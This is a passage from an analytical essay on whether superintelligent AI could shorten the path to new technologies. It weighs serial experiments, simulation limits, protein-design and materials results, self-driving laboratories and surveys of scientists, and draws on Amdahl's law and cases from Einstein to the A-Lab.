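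He guesses that powerful AI would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times faster and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one discovery a year, often a new measuring tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took about 25 years to see what they could do with it. This is decent evidence that p is high for the discoveries themselves, but weaker evidence about the years of development that follow.

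Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. These views are consistent because he expects each line of research to need a certain number of rounds of experiments that cannot be skipped, while many lines could run at once.

John Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, had noticed the same thing about computers. On a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three practical programs in which 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of about 110 to 200, but they reported more than 1,000 because they gave the larger machine a larger problem. The parallel work grew with the number of processors, while the serial part barely grew.

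A single technology is a job of fixed size, so Amdahl's limit applies to it. The gap as a whole is more like Gustafson's case, because it contains thousands of technologies that AIs could work on at the same time. Superintelligence might therefore increase the number of new inventions far more than it shortens the time to any one of them. That would help least with technologies at the end of a long development path.

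Two commenters in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* think Amodei treats the limits as too firm. One doubts that anyone can be confident there are no ways round most of these bottlenecks, given many times more thought than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. The other argues that AI would reach nanotechnology fairly quickly even if experiments were slow, and that nanotechnology would then speed up the experiments. That may be right about later experiments, but the work of developing nanotechnology has to be done in laboratories that don't yet have it.

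### A better designer may choose different steps

The weakest assumption in Amdahl's law is that the list of steps is fixed. The share p applies to only one way of reaching a goal, and there may be others.

Suppose there is a second way to do the ten-year project that takes twenty years of thinking, perhaps because the engineers must analyse every part in detail, but only one year of testing. Human engineers would reject it because it takes 21 years instead of ten. For an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, the original route takes four years and two days, and the second takes one year and a week. By the second route, the AI finishes almost ten times faster than the human team, well above the 2.5-fold ceiling on the original route. So when thinking becomes much faster, routes that people sensibly avoided can become the best ones, and p measured on human projects will tend to be too low.

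Real projects do change in this way, as Clarke's relay did when the transistor made its crews unnecessary. Kelly assumed that defeating ageing requires a detailed understanding of how cells age, but *Think Twice* raises the possibility that a treatment could work without that understanding by repairing damage faster than it builds up. Amodei observes that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. In a standard trial, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Amdahl conceded that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, although it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

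Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes the economic version of this point. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks through a general process, but real companies would have strong incentives to aim research at whatever was holding them back. Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest such changes to the model than to build a model that includes them.

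Redesign has limits. A new route may need an instrument that nobody has built, and building it would take serial time too, as the larger particle accelerator would. Sometimes the goal itself involves waiting. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but notes that people might not know by then whether it had. Researchers could look for early signs in the blood, but they would have to trust that those signs predict how long people live.

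### How to find out how far p can rise

Laboratory timesheets would show the current value of p, but only for the routes that people now choose. Comparing teams that reached the same goal in different ways would be more useful. If the best teams needed a tenth as many consecutive tests as ordinary ones, skill must replace much of the testing. If every team needed about the same number, the tests are probably unavoidable, unless all the teams copied the same method.

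Researchers could also test AI systems directly by giving a system only what scientists knew before some past discovery, letting it request experiments, and counting the rounds it needed. The system's training data might include the answer, so a fair test would use unpublished results. Repeating the test with more capable systems would show whether the number of rounds keeps falling or settles at a minimum.

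Research spending would provide a third kind of evidence. As AI makes thinking cheaper, the share spent on laboratories and equipment will rise if the elasticity is below one and fall if it is above one. Jones and Tonetti's figures for computers are a test of this kind for the whole economy. But a rising share in the first few years wouldn't be conclusive, because laboratories would still be using methods that people designed when thinking was expensive.

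## How much can be worked out without experiments

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think a superintelligence could do without most experiments. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they list six ways in which thought can replace some of the waiting:

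- Reread old data, which may already contain the answer.
- Find a quicker test that is about as reliable.
- Run many quick, less reliable tests side by side and combine the results.
- Put many questions into one complicated test and do the hard work of untangling the answers.
- Build equipment that tests faster. They imagine ordering one bacterium that makes every drug on a list, instead of ordering each drug separately.
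- Design a device that works whichever of the leading guesses is true, and skip the test.

People already work out a lot in advance when tests are expensive. Software companies release programs and fix what breaks, but the builders of a space probe work hard to get it right before launch, and they give it general-purpose instruments so that they can run new experiments later. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished in 13 years instead of 15 and cost $300 million less than the planned $3 billion. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This shows how much faster work can go once the equipment exists, but the project took years to get that far and finished only two years early.

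Yudkowsky and Soares give GPS as an example of a design that works whether or not a prediction is right. General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that clocks on the satellites should gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Their satellites would carry two clocks, one corrected for this and one not. The engineers of NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977, instead built a correction they could switch on from the ground. They ran the satellite's caesium clock for about 20 days without it, found that the clock gained within 1 per cent of the predicted amount, and turned the correction on.

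A designer who doesn't know which of two outcomes will occur can easily add a switch that lets the machine handle either one. Thirty such uncertainties have about a billion possible combinations of outcomes. If each uncertainty affects a separate part of the machine, thirty switches are enough, but if the parts affect each other, the designer may need a different machine for each combination.

### What Einstein had to go on

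General relativity is also their main example of how much a good mind can get from old data. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun shifts slowly. After astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds a century remained that Newton's theory could not explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915 Einstein found that his new theory adds a shift in each orbit, in radians, of

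Δφ = 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e is a measure of how elongated the orbit is. Others had already measured all of these, so the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century with nothing left to adjust.

Two years earlier, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had done the same calculation for a previous version of the theory and got 18. So the old data counted against a wrong theory and for a better one, without any wait for a new experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scientists undervalue this kind of evidence because they worry, with some reason, about theories made to fit facts already known. They hold that careful thinkers could tell Einstein was right well before anyone tested the theory on new data.

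That test came in May 1919, when Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson's teams photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to see how much the Sun's gravity bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the test came eight years after the theory and that the result agreed precisely. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first proposed looking for the effect at an eclipse, but he finished the theory in 1915, three and a half years before the test. In 1911 he predicted a shift of about 0.83 arcseconds, roughly half the 1.75 that he predicted in 1915. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure the shift in 1912, and war spoiled another in 1914. Had either succeeded, it would have shown that his 1911 prediction was wrong.

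The agreement was also imprecise. The three sets of photographs gave 1.98, 1.61 and 0.93 arcseconds, and the astronomers gave little weight to the last because the telescope had lost focus. Still, the eclipse provided evidence against a rival explanation that Mercury's motion could not rule out. In 1906 the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had accounted for the same 43 arcseconds with a cloud of dust around the Sun. His explanation was less convincing than Einstein's because it had quantities he could adjust, but it fitted Mercury's motion. Dust would not, however, have bent starlight by the amount Einstein predicted.

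We also remember Einstein because he was right. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted it would be from small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1859, he discovered the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which he also explained by an unseen planet, this time near the Sun. Astronomers searched for that planet for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier used similar data and reasoning both times, and only observation showed that the first prediction was right and the second was wrong.

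General relativity is probably a poor guide to most of the gap between possible and built technology. It replaced one simple law with another and, in its 1915 form, had no new constants, so matching one measurement accurately could be strong evidence for it. Physicists have known the law underlying battery chemistry since the 1920s, but an engineer who wants a better battery still needs to know how fast dozens of reactions run on particular surfaces at particular temperatures, and how each rate changes as the battery ages. Measuring one rate usually tells her little about the others.

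### Why knowing the equations is not enough

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. A computer that could solve them exactly would replace many experiments.

An exact quantum description needs a number for every combination of states the particles could be in, so its size grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle has two possible states, ten particles need 1,024 numbers, fifty need about 10¹⁵, and three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That last figure is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so no improvement in ordinary computers would let them store the full description.

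Chemists therefore approximate. In most ordinary molecules, each electron responds mainly to the average effect of all the others. The standard accurate method, CCSD(T), starts from this average and then corrects for the way pairs of electrons, and approximately triples, avoid each other. It is very accurate for small molecules, but the computation it needs grows as about the seventh power of the size of the system. Doubling the system takes 2⁷, or 128, times as much computation, and a million times more computing power would allow a system only about seven times larger. Newer, cleverer versions need far less computation because they treat distant electrons roughly, and in 2013 chemists used one on a small protein of 644 atoms. That calculation covered a single fixed arrangement of the atoms, whereas a working protein moves constantly and sits in water.

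Density functional theory is cheaper still. It works with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking them all, and its cost grows as roughly the cube of the system's size. Its errors look small but can matter a great deal, because the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross:

rate ∝ e^(−E/RT)

The rate of a chemical reaction is roughly proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the height of the energy barrier, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, changing E by 5.7 kilojoules per mole, less than 2 per cent of the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms, changes the rate tenfold. Some widely used versions of density functional theory often miss barriers by around 17 kilojoules per mole, which makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The errors partly cancel when a chemist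 compares two similar catalysts, so the calculations may still show which is better. The approximations are least reliable where many electrons strongly affect each other, as in the metal cluster that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A large quantum computer could model such systems accurately with much less computation, but people would have to build one first.

Engineers have an advantage over scientists here because they can choose what to simulate. They can leave wide margins, as Drexler's method requires, and favour stiff, simple parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate. A biologist who wants to know why a cell dies has to study that cell, however hard it is to simulate.

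Chaos sets a different limit, because small errors in a chaotic system's starting conditions keep doubling. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate add only about ten doublings, or twenty days of useful forecast. Real forecasts gain less, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster, and meteorologists put the limit at around two weeks. This is why Amodei treats chaos as a limit even for very powerful AI. But chaos restricts forecasting more than building. Engineers can't predict the path of each molecule in an engine's cylinder, but they don't need to, because the pressure depends on the average. Pilots can fly through turbulence that no one can forecast in detail, because they correct as they go.

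A simulation also describes only what someone puts into it. One phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity roughly a million times better, so a perfect calculation for pure silicon would greatly underestimate the conductivity of a sample with that impurity.

In July 2023, a South Korean team claimed that a material they named LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Within days, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that the ideal crystal had an electronic feature that some superconductors share. The calculation was encouraging, but it could not show what was in the Korean samples. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, noticed that their resistance dropped sharply at about 104 °C, the temperature at which copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, changes its structure. This behaviour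 was already in the literature. A German group then grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they barely conducted at all. Jain had worked out his explanation from existing data, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, and the new crystals confirmed it.

### Learning from examples instead of equations

Another approach is to train a model on known cases and skip most of the physics. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold this way, using about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and deposited since 1971, and very large databases of protein sequences. The sequences help because when two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold typically placed a protein's backbone to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues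 compared its predictions with crystal measurements in 2023 and concluded that the predictions speed up measurement but don't replace it.

Chemists do something similar for the forces between atoms. They calculate the forces in many small arrangements of atoms with density functional theory, then train a neural network to reproduce them thousands of times faster. OMol25, a collection that Meta and its partners released in 2025, contains more than 100 million such calculations, which took about six billion processor-hours. Because none of them is a measurement, a network trained on them can be no more reliable than density functional theory unless someone corrects it. In 2019, Justin Smith and colleagues made such a correction by training a model on about five million density functional theory calculations and then adjusting it with about 500,000 more accurate ones, close to CCSD(T) quality.

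Nobody knows how often the predicted materials work. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME project used learned models to propose 2.2 million new crystals and rated 381,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of those. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the 0.2 per cent that had been made is not a success rate.

The figures for protein design are much better. A common task is to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Before learned models, usually fewer than 1 per cent of designs worked. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported 19 per cent with RFdiffusion, a model that also learned from measured protein structures. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs worked, or about 27 per cent, with at least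 one working for 14 of the 15 targets. Claude models ran specialised design programs for a day or two with almost no human help, and two outside companies, Adaptyv and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

Anthropic puts the typical success rate for designing binding proteins today at 10 to 15 per cent. Most of the targets were standard ones that researchers had studied extensively, which probably helped, though the company told Claude to check that its designs were original. Results varied widely between targets. For RBX1, 40 per cent of the designs from one set of runs bound, compared with 3.7 per cent of entries in an earlier competition. For maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface is hard to bind, testers confirmed none of 90 designs. Anthropic doesn't know why its less capable model succeeded on TNFα when its more capable one failed. These tests measured only whether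 the proteins bind, which is the first step towards a drug.

How useful a 27 per cent success rate is depends on what an engineer is making. If a laboratory tests 30 designs at once, and each has an independent 27 per cent chance, at least one will almost certainly work. At the same rate, a machine that needs ten new proteins, all of which have to work the first time, has about two chances in a million of working. So partly reliable predictions save the most time where people can test the parts separately, and less where faults appear only after assembly.

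### An enzyme system found in old data

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the discovery of a new enzyme system, which Claude found mostly by analyzing existing data. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave only high-level direction, asking Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months to do the same work.

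By examining the DNA itself, one copy of Claude found a gene for an unknown protein and a long row of repeated DNA beside a reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resembled those that led biologists to CRISPR. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort genes by features chosen beforehand, so they miss other kinds of oddities.

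Part of the next step also used old data. Other scientists had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria for a study published in 2022 that did not look at this system. Anthropic's team found in those records that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, as Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does. A 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described one of these enzymes and the stretch of DNA next to it, though not the repeats, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*.

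The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said days later that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his claim that his group has studied the enzymes for four years and found the RNA molecules more than a year ago, in the same 2022 data. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot see them.

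In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work, but he suspects that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the announcement suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes in the same article that four of the paper's six authors are senior experts in the field.

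If Mestre's results reached the model, or if the scientists knew where to look, the 21 hours may measure how quickly Claude can find something that somebody had already found. But this dispute has little effect on whether old data can hold undiscovered things, because Mestre says his group found the RNA by rereading another team's experiment. Everyone agrees that the RNA's function is still unknown, and Anthropic's scientists are now doing laboratory work to find it.

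### Which questions existing data can settle

Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer to how far rereading can go. If A and B are two explanations and D is everything anyone has measured, then

odds of A over B after seeing D = odds before × P(D given A) / P(D given B)

A better thinker can work out the last fraction where others could not, as Einstein did for Mercury. She can realise that a forgotten measurement belongs in D, as Jain did, or think of an explanation C that nobody had considered. But if A and B make the measurements in D equally likely, the fraction is 1, and thinking harder about D will not help her choose between them. She then has only the odds she started with, which may favour the simpler explanation, as they did when Einstein's theory competed with the dust-cloud explanation.

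Existing data can settle a question if somebody has measured the thing itself, a great many things like it, or something the answer would have affected. Such data can usually establish the shape of an ordinary protein or whether a DNA database contains an odd pattern, although Anthropic warns that mixing different versions of a genome or treating partial genomes as complete can ruin an analysis. Existing data cannot establish whether a new drug harms the liver of one patient in ten thousand, unless the harm comes from a mechanism researchers have already seen in other drugs.

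Even careful analysis of good data often has to be followed by another experiment. For the second part of its August report, Anthropic gave Claude a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a compound. Claude identified four signals that probably came from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed checking by adding heavy water, which makes such signals shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already run that check three days after the first measurement, and two of the four signals had disappeared.

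For any technology that is physically possible but not yet built, an engineer could list the facts its design depends on, then cross off those already on record and those she can calculate with a safe margin. Someone has to measure the rest, in sequence where one result determines what to measure next.

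## How many physical experiments can be run

A laboratory can make only so many of those measurements at once. For each test, somebody has to make a sample, prepare it, get time on an instrument, run the test and record the conditions carefully enough for the result to be interpretable. The slowest of these steps limits experimental throughput, the number of informative physical tests completed per unit of time.

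In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The project picks six to make, but the instrument's schedule has time to measure only two. A hundred times as many proposals would still lead to two measurements. More instrument time would help until the team had measured all six samples. After that, the limit would be how many samples it could make.

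Scarce equipment limits how many experiments can be run. An accelerator has a limited number of hours of beam time a year, and a telescope has a limited number of nights. Preparing specimens takes skilled workers, and a facility may require a safety review before anyone uses the instrument. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that ethics approval for work on people or animals and legal agreements for sharing materials take many months. Some opportunities can't be repeated, such as observing the 1912 eclipse, which rain hid.

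Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from the journal Nature in which limits on time and money mattered. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates hypotheses, how to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers. Overnight it produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. Weeks later she repeated the request, adding the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and it returned no viable hypothesis.

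### Trading number against time

A laboratory that can run many tests at once can sometimes finish in fewer rounds. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which an alloy part starts to fail, and divides the possible range into 1,024 equal intervals. Each test holds one specimen at the boundary between two intervals and shows whether the failure temperature is above or below that boundary.

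Suppose a researcher needs to find which of 1,024 intervals contains a threshold. If she tests one specimen at a time, each result halves the range, and ten tests in sequence find the interval. If she tests 31 specimens at once, she can space them evenly to divide the range into 32 blocks of 32 intervals. The results show which block contains the threshold, and a second round of 31 finds the interval within it. With 1,023 specimens, she can test every boundary in one round. In general, k tests per round over r rounds can search (k + 1)^r intervals.

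| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

If each round takes a month, testing 31 specimens per round instead of one saves eight months. Going from 31 to 1,022 saves nothing, and adding one more saves another month. Extra capacity therefore saves a lot of time at first and then very little, while the total number of specimens she uses rises a hundredfold.

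Thinking can also replace some of these experiments. If a theory first narrowed the threshold to 32 neighbouring intervals, the engineer with 31 specimens would need one fewer round of tests.

Many real questions are harder because the possible answers have no order. If only one of a chemist's 1,024 unrelated candidate catalysts works, each failed test rules out only one candidate, and testing them one by one takes about 512 tests on average. Combinations make the list much longer. An alloy with five ingredients, each at ten possible levels, has 100,000 recipes, and the chemist can't test the ingredients separately if they affect each other.

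Sometimes nobody can list the experiments in advance, because the right test only makes sense after an earlier one has failed. In 1945 William Shockley at Bell Labs expected an electric field to control the current through a thin layer of silicon, but his colleagues found almost no effect. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. He and Walter Brattain began to study the surface, and in December 1947 they had a working transistor of a different design. A thousand parallel tests of Shockley's device, with different thicknesses and voltages, would probably all have failed.

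### Where a computer can do the checking

Mathematics shows how fast research can go when tests cost almost nothing. The degree–diameter problem asks how many points a network can have if each point has at most d links and any two points are at most k steps apart. There is a simple upper limit:

1 + d + d(d − 1) + … + d(d − 1)^(k−1)

If each point in a network has at most three links, and any two points are at most two steps apart, the network can have at most ten points, and a network of ten exists. For most larger values nobody knows the maximum, so people look for larger examples. Finding one is hard, but a program can check it by measuring the distance between every pair of points.

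A public table records the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of d and k. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records across 80 of these combinations in 2026 up to 7 October, far more than the table's log lists for earlier years. He cautions that the older entries are incomplete and that the count doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote when given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of the company's most intensive ChatGPT service. Many of the proofs come with versions that can be verified by Lean, a program that checks each logical step, but the others may contain errors. Even in mathematics, people may soon spend more time reviewing and absorbing results than finding them.

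*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, contrasts mathematics, where checks cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A program that proposes a million bad networks wastes only a little electricity, but if it proposes a million bad drugs, someone has to make them or find a good reason to rule them out. The mathematical results are therefore a poor guide to how fast most physical technologies will advance, except those held back by a missing algorithm.

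### Signs of a queue

Some early data suggest that ideas are starting to accumulate faster than laboratories can test them. In September 2026, researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, published the first results of a project on how scientists use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a sample of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of scientists. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

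The researchers reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 per cent said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output.

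Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) adds that 24 per cent of the researchers named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint. This was the most common answer, and it rose to 30 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering, though most researchers there still named something else. Sina also reports that researchers put about a fifth of the time they saved into experiments and data collection. That would be about 1.4 hours a week, on top of the nearly eight hours that many already spent. AI therefore seems to slightly increase the number of experiments scientists can run by reducing their desk work.

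The survey relies on scientists' self-reports, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have overrepresented frequent AI users. The survey also didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble that many seem worth considering, but he was guessing. If most are poor, a long queue of them does little harm as long as somebody can pick out the good ones.

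Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. This is consistent with AI speeding up desk work while leaving laboratory work unchanged. In their survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan were unlikely to be sceptics.

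Choosing experiments better can make up for running fewer of them, but only until every test succeeds. When fewer than 1 per cent of designed binding proteins worked, a laboratory needed more than a hundred tests for each success. At the 27 per cent success rate that Anthropic reported, it needs about four. Even perfect choices would bring less than another fourfold gain on the same task, and after that a laboratory could get more successes only by running more tests.

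### How a self-driving laboratory works

Robots might provide those tests. A self-driving laboratory combines robots that do experiments with software that chooses the next one. The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders such as battery materials. In its original form, it worked like this:

1. Researchers chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable.
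2. Software trained on published recipes suggested starting powders and a furnace temperature.
3. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, then heated them.
4. A robot ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine, whose pattern of reflections depends on how the atoms are arranged.
5. Software estimated how much of the sample was the intended compound.
6. If it was less than half, the software tried another recipe, using what earlier attempts had revealed about how the powders react.

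In 2023 Gerbrand Ceder's team reported in Nature that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, more than two a day. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues went through the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials.

The critics' main objection was that the calculations assumed an ordered structure, with two kinds of metal atom in separate, regular positions. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the atoms had probably mixed at random over the same positions, which made the product a compound chemists already knew. The two arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns, so a program that only looks for a match to the predicted compound can find one when the compound isn't there. *Nature* later published a correction (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science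 experiments 24/7*).

The robots had mixed and heated the powders as planned, and the failure was mostly in interpreting the results. A superintelligence would presumably interpret X-ray patterns much better than the 2023 software did. But if two arrangements of atoms give nearly identical patterns, it would need another measurement to tell them apart, such as one using neutrons, which few places in the world can supply.

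Sisson says the A-Lab now runs its cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That figure describes how fast the lab makes and measures samples, not how many discoveries are confirmed. People still set the direction and repair the machines. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, work stops and a graduate student gets an e-mail, logs in remotely and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. Commercial equipment is also designed for human users, and at first the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

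Inc. Russia reports that in a 2026 chemistry project, Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one took 31 days to develop and test a new way of joining carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Their AI systems planned the first 384 experiments in half an hour, and a robotic laboratory ran them. Most of these experiments failed. Chemists found that some ingredients were incompatible and helped the systems change the conditions. The project eventually produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

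Faster planning could have saved at most half an hour of the 31 days. Better planning might have saved more, if a good enough chemist could have predicted the incompatibility.

Automation works best when the tests are alike. Sina reports that the US National Science Foundation has given Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory meant to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years. That is about 200 a day, at about $67 each if the grant covers the full cost. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that current systems can automate a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

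### The scarcity inversion

DeBardeleben asks what would limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task a computer can do. He answers that reasoning would become plentiful and science would instead be limited by four things: choosing worthwhile questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing which claims the evidence supports, and having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He calls this shift the "scarcity inversion".

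He raises a serious objection to this himself. Choosing questions and judging evidence are both forms of reasoning, so the same AI should make them easy too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference cannot supply, such as the result of a measurement nobody has made, or authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution.

The reply is right about measurements, but it drops much of the original list. If AI can choose experiments and weigh evidence better than people can, those limits mostly become a need for more measurements. DeBardeleben gives a reason to doubt that choosing experiments would become easy. The projects in a programme can each look sensible while all resting on the same mistaken assumption, and AI models trained on the same data may share the mistake. He suggests reserving some experiments that could overturn the assumptions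 behind the rest. That is probably good advice for a superintelligence too, but it would use only a fraction of the available tests.

Research is also limited by who has the authority to approve experiments. A government could lift that limit tomorrow by letting AI systems approve their own experiments, however unwise that might be, but the experiments would still have to be run to get the measurements.

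The remaining item, access to the physical world, is scarce only relative to reasoning. If AI made thinking a million times cheaper and experiments ten times cheaper, experiments would be scarcer than thinking, as DeBardeleben expects, but scientists could still run ten times as many for the same money. He identifies the limit but doesn't show how restrictive it would be.

### Whether AI could build the laboratories

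Optimists answer that AI would also design and build the missing laboratories. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, because anyone who wants more of them can build more chips and data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence would also build tools that run tests faster. Companies have begun to connect AI to laboratory equipment. According to Sina, Anthropic tried linking Claude to liquid-handling machines and robotic arms, and has since set up its own biology laboratory near San Francisco.

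More laboratories could save years. Suppose a technology needs 20 consecutive rounds of 5,000 tests, and each test occupies an instrument for a week. With 100 instruments, each round takes 50 weeks and the whole programme about 19 years. With 5,000 instruments, the whole programme takes 20 weeks. More than 5,000 would help only if running more tests per round reduced the number of rounds. If factories doubled the number of instruments every six months, going from 100 to 5,000 would take nearly three years. Even if testing didn't start until then, the programme would finish in just over three years.

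The Human Genome Project is the optimists' favourite example, and it did speed up in roughly this way. Automatic DNA sequencers had been on sale since 1987, but technicians still had to pour slabs of gel and load the samples by hand. Around 1999 the large centres switched to machines that drew samples into 96 thin tubes automatically and ran for most of a day with little attention. By 2000 the project's centres together read about 1,000 letters of DNA a second, day and night.

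Chemists had first sequenced DNA in such tubes in 1990, so turning a demonstration into a reliable product took most of a decade. Better designers could probably have done some of the engineering faster, but part of that time went into building and testing prototypes.

But sequencing is unusually easy to expand, because researchers can list nearly all the work in advance. Each read covers about 500 letters, so covering three billion letters eight times takes about 48 million reads. Once the centres had a rough map of the chromosomes, they could do most of the reads in any order and on identical machines. Unlike the search for the transistor, the project resembled the engineer's test of all 1,023 boundaries at once.

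Even so, the finished genome of 2003 lacked about 8 per cent of the DNA, which remained unread until 2022. Most of the missing DNA repeated the same sequence for so long that nobody could work out how the short reads fitted together. Filling the gaps took new instruments that read many thousands of letters at a time, and a hundred times as many of the 1999 machines would not have done it.

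## Processes that take a fixed time

Adding instruments does little to shorten a test that lasts ten years. Under Amdahl's law, such waits help limit how much the whole process can speed up, so it matters how many of them really cannot be shortened.

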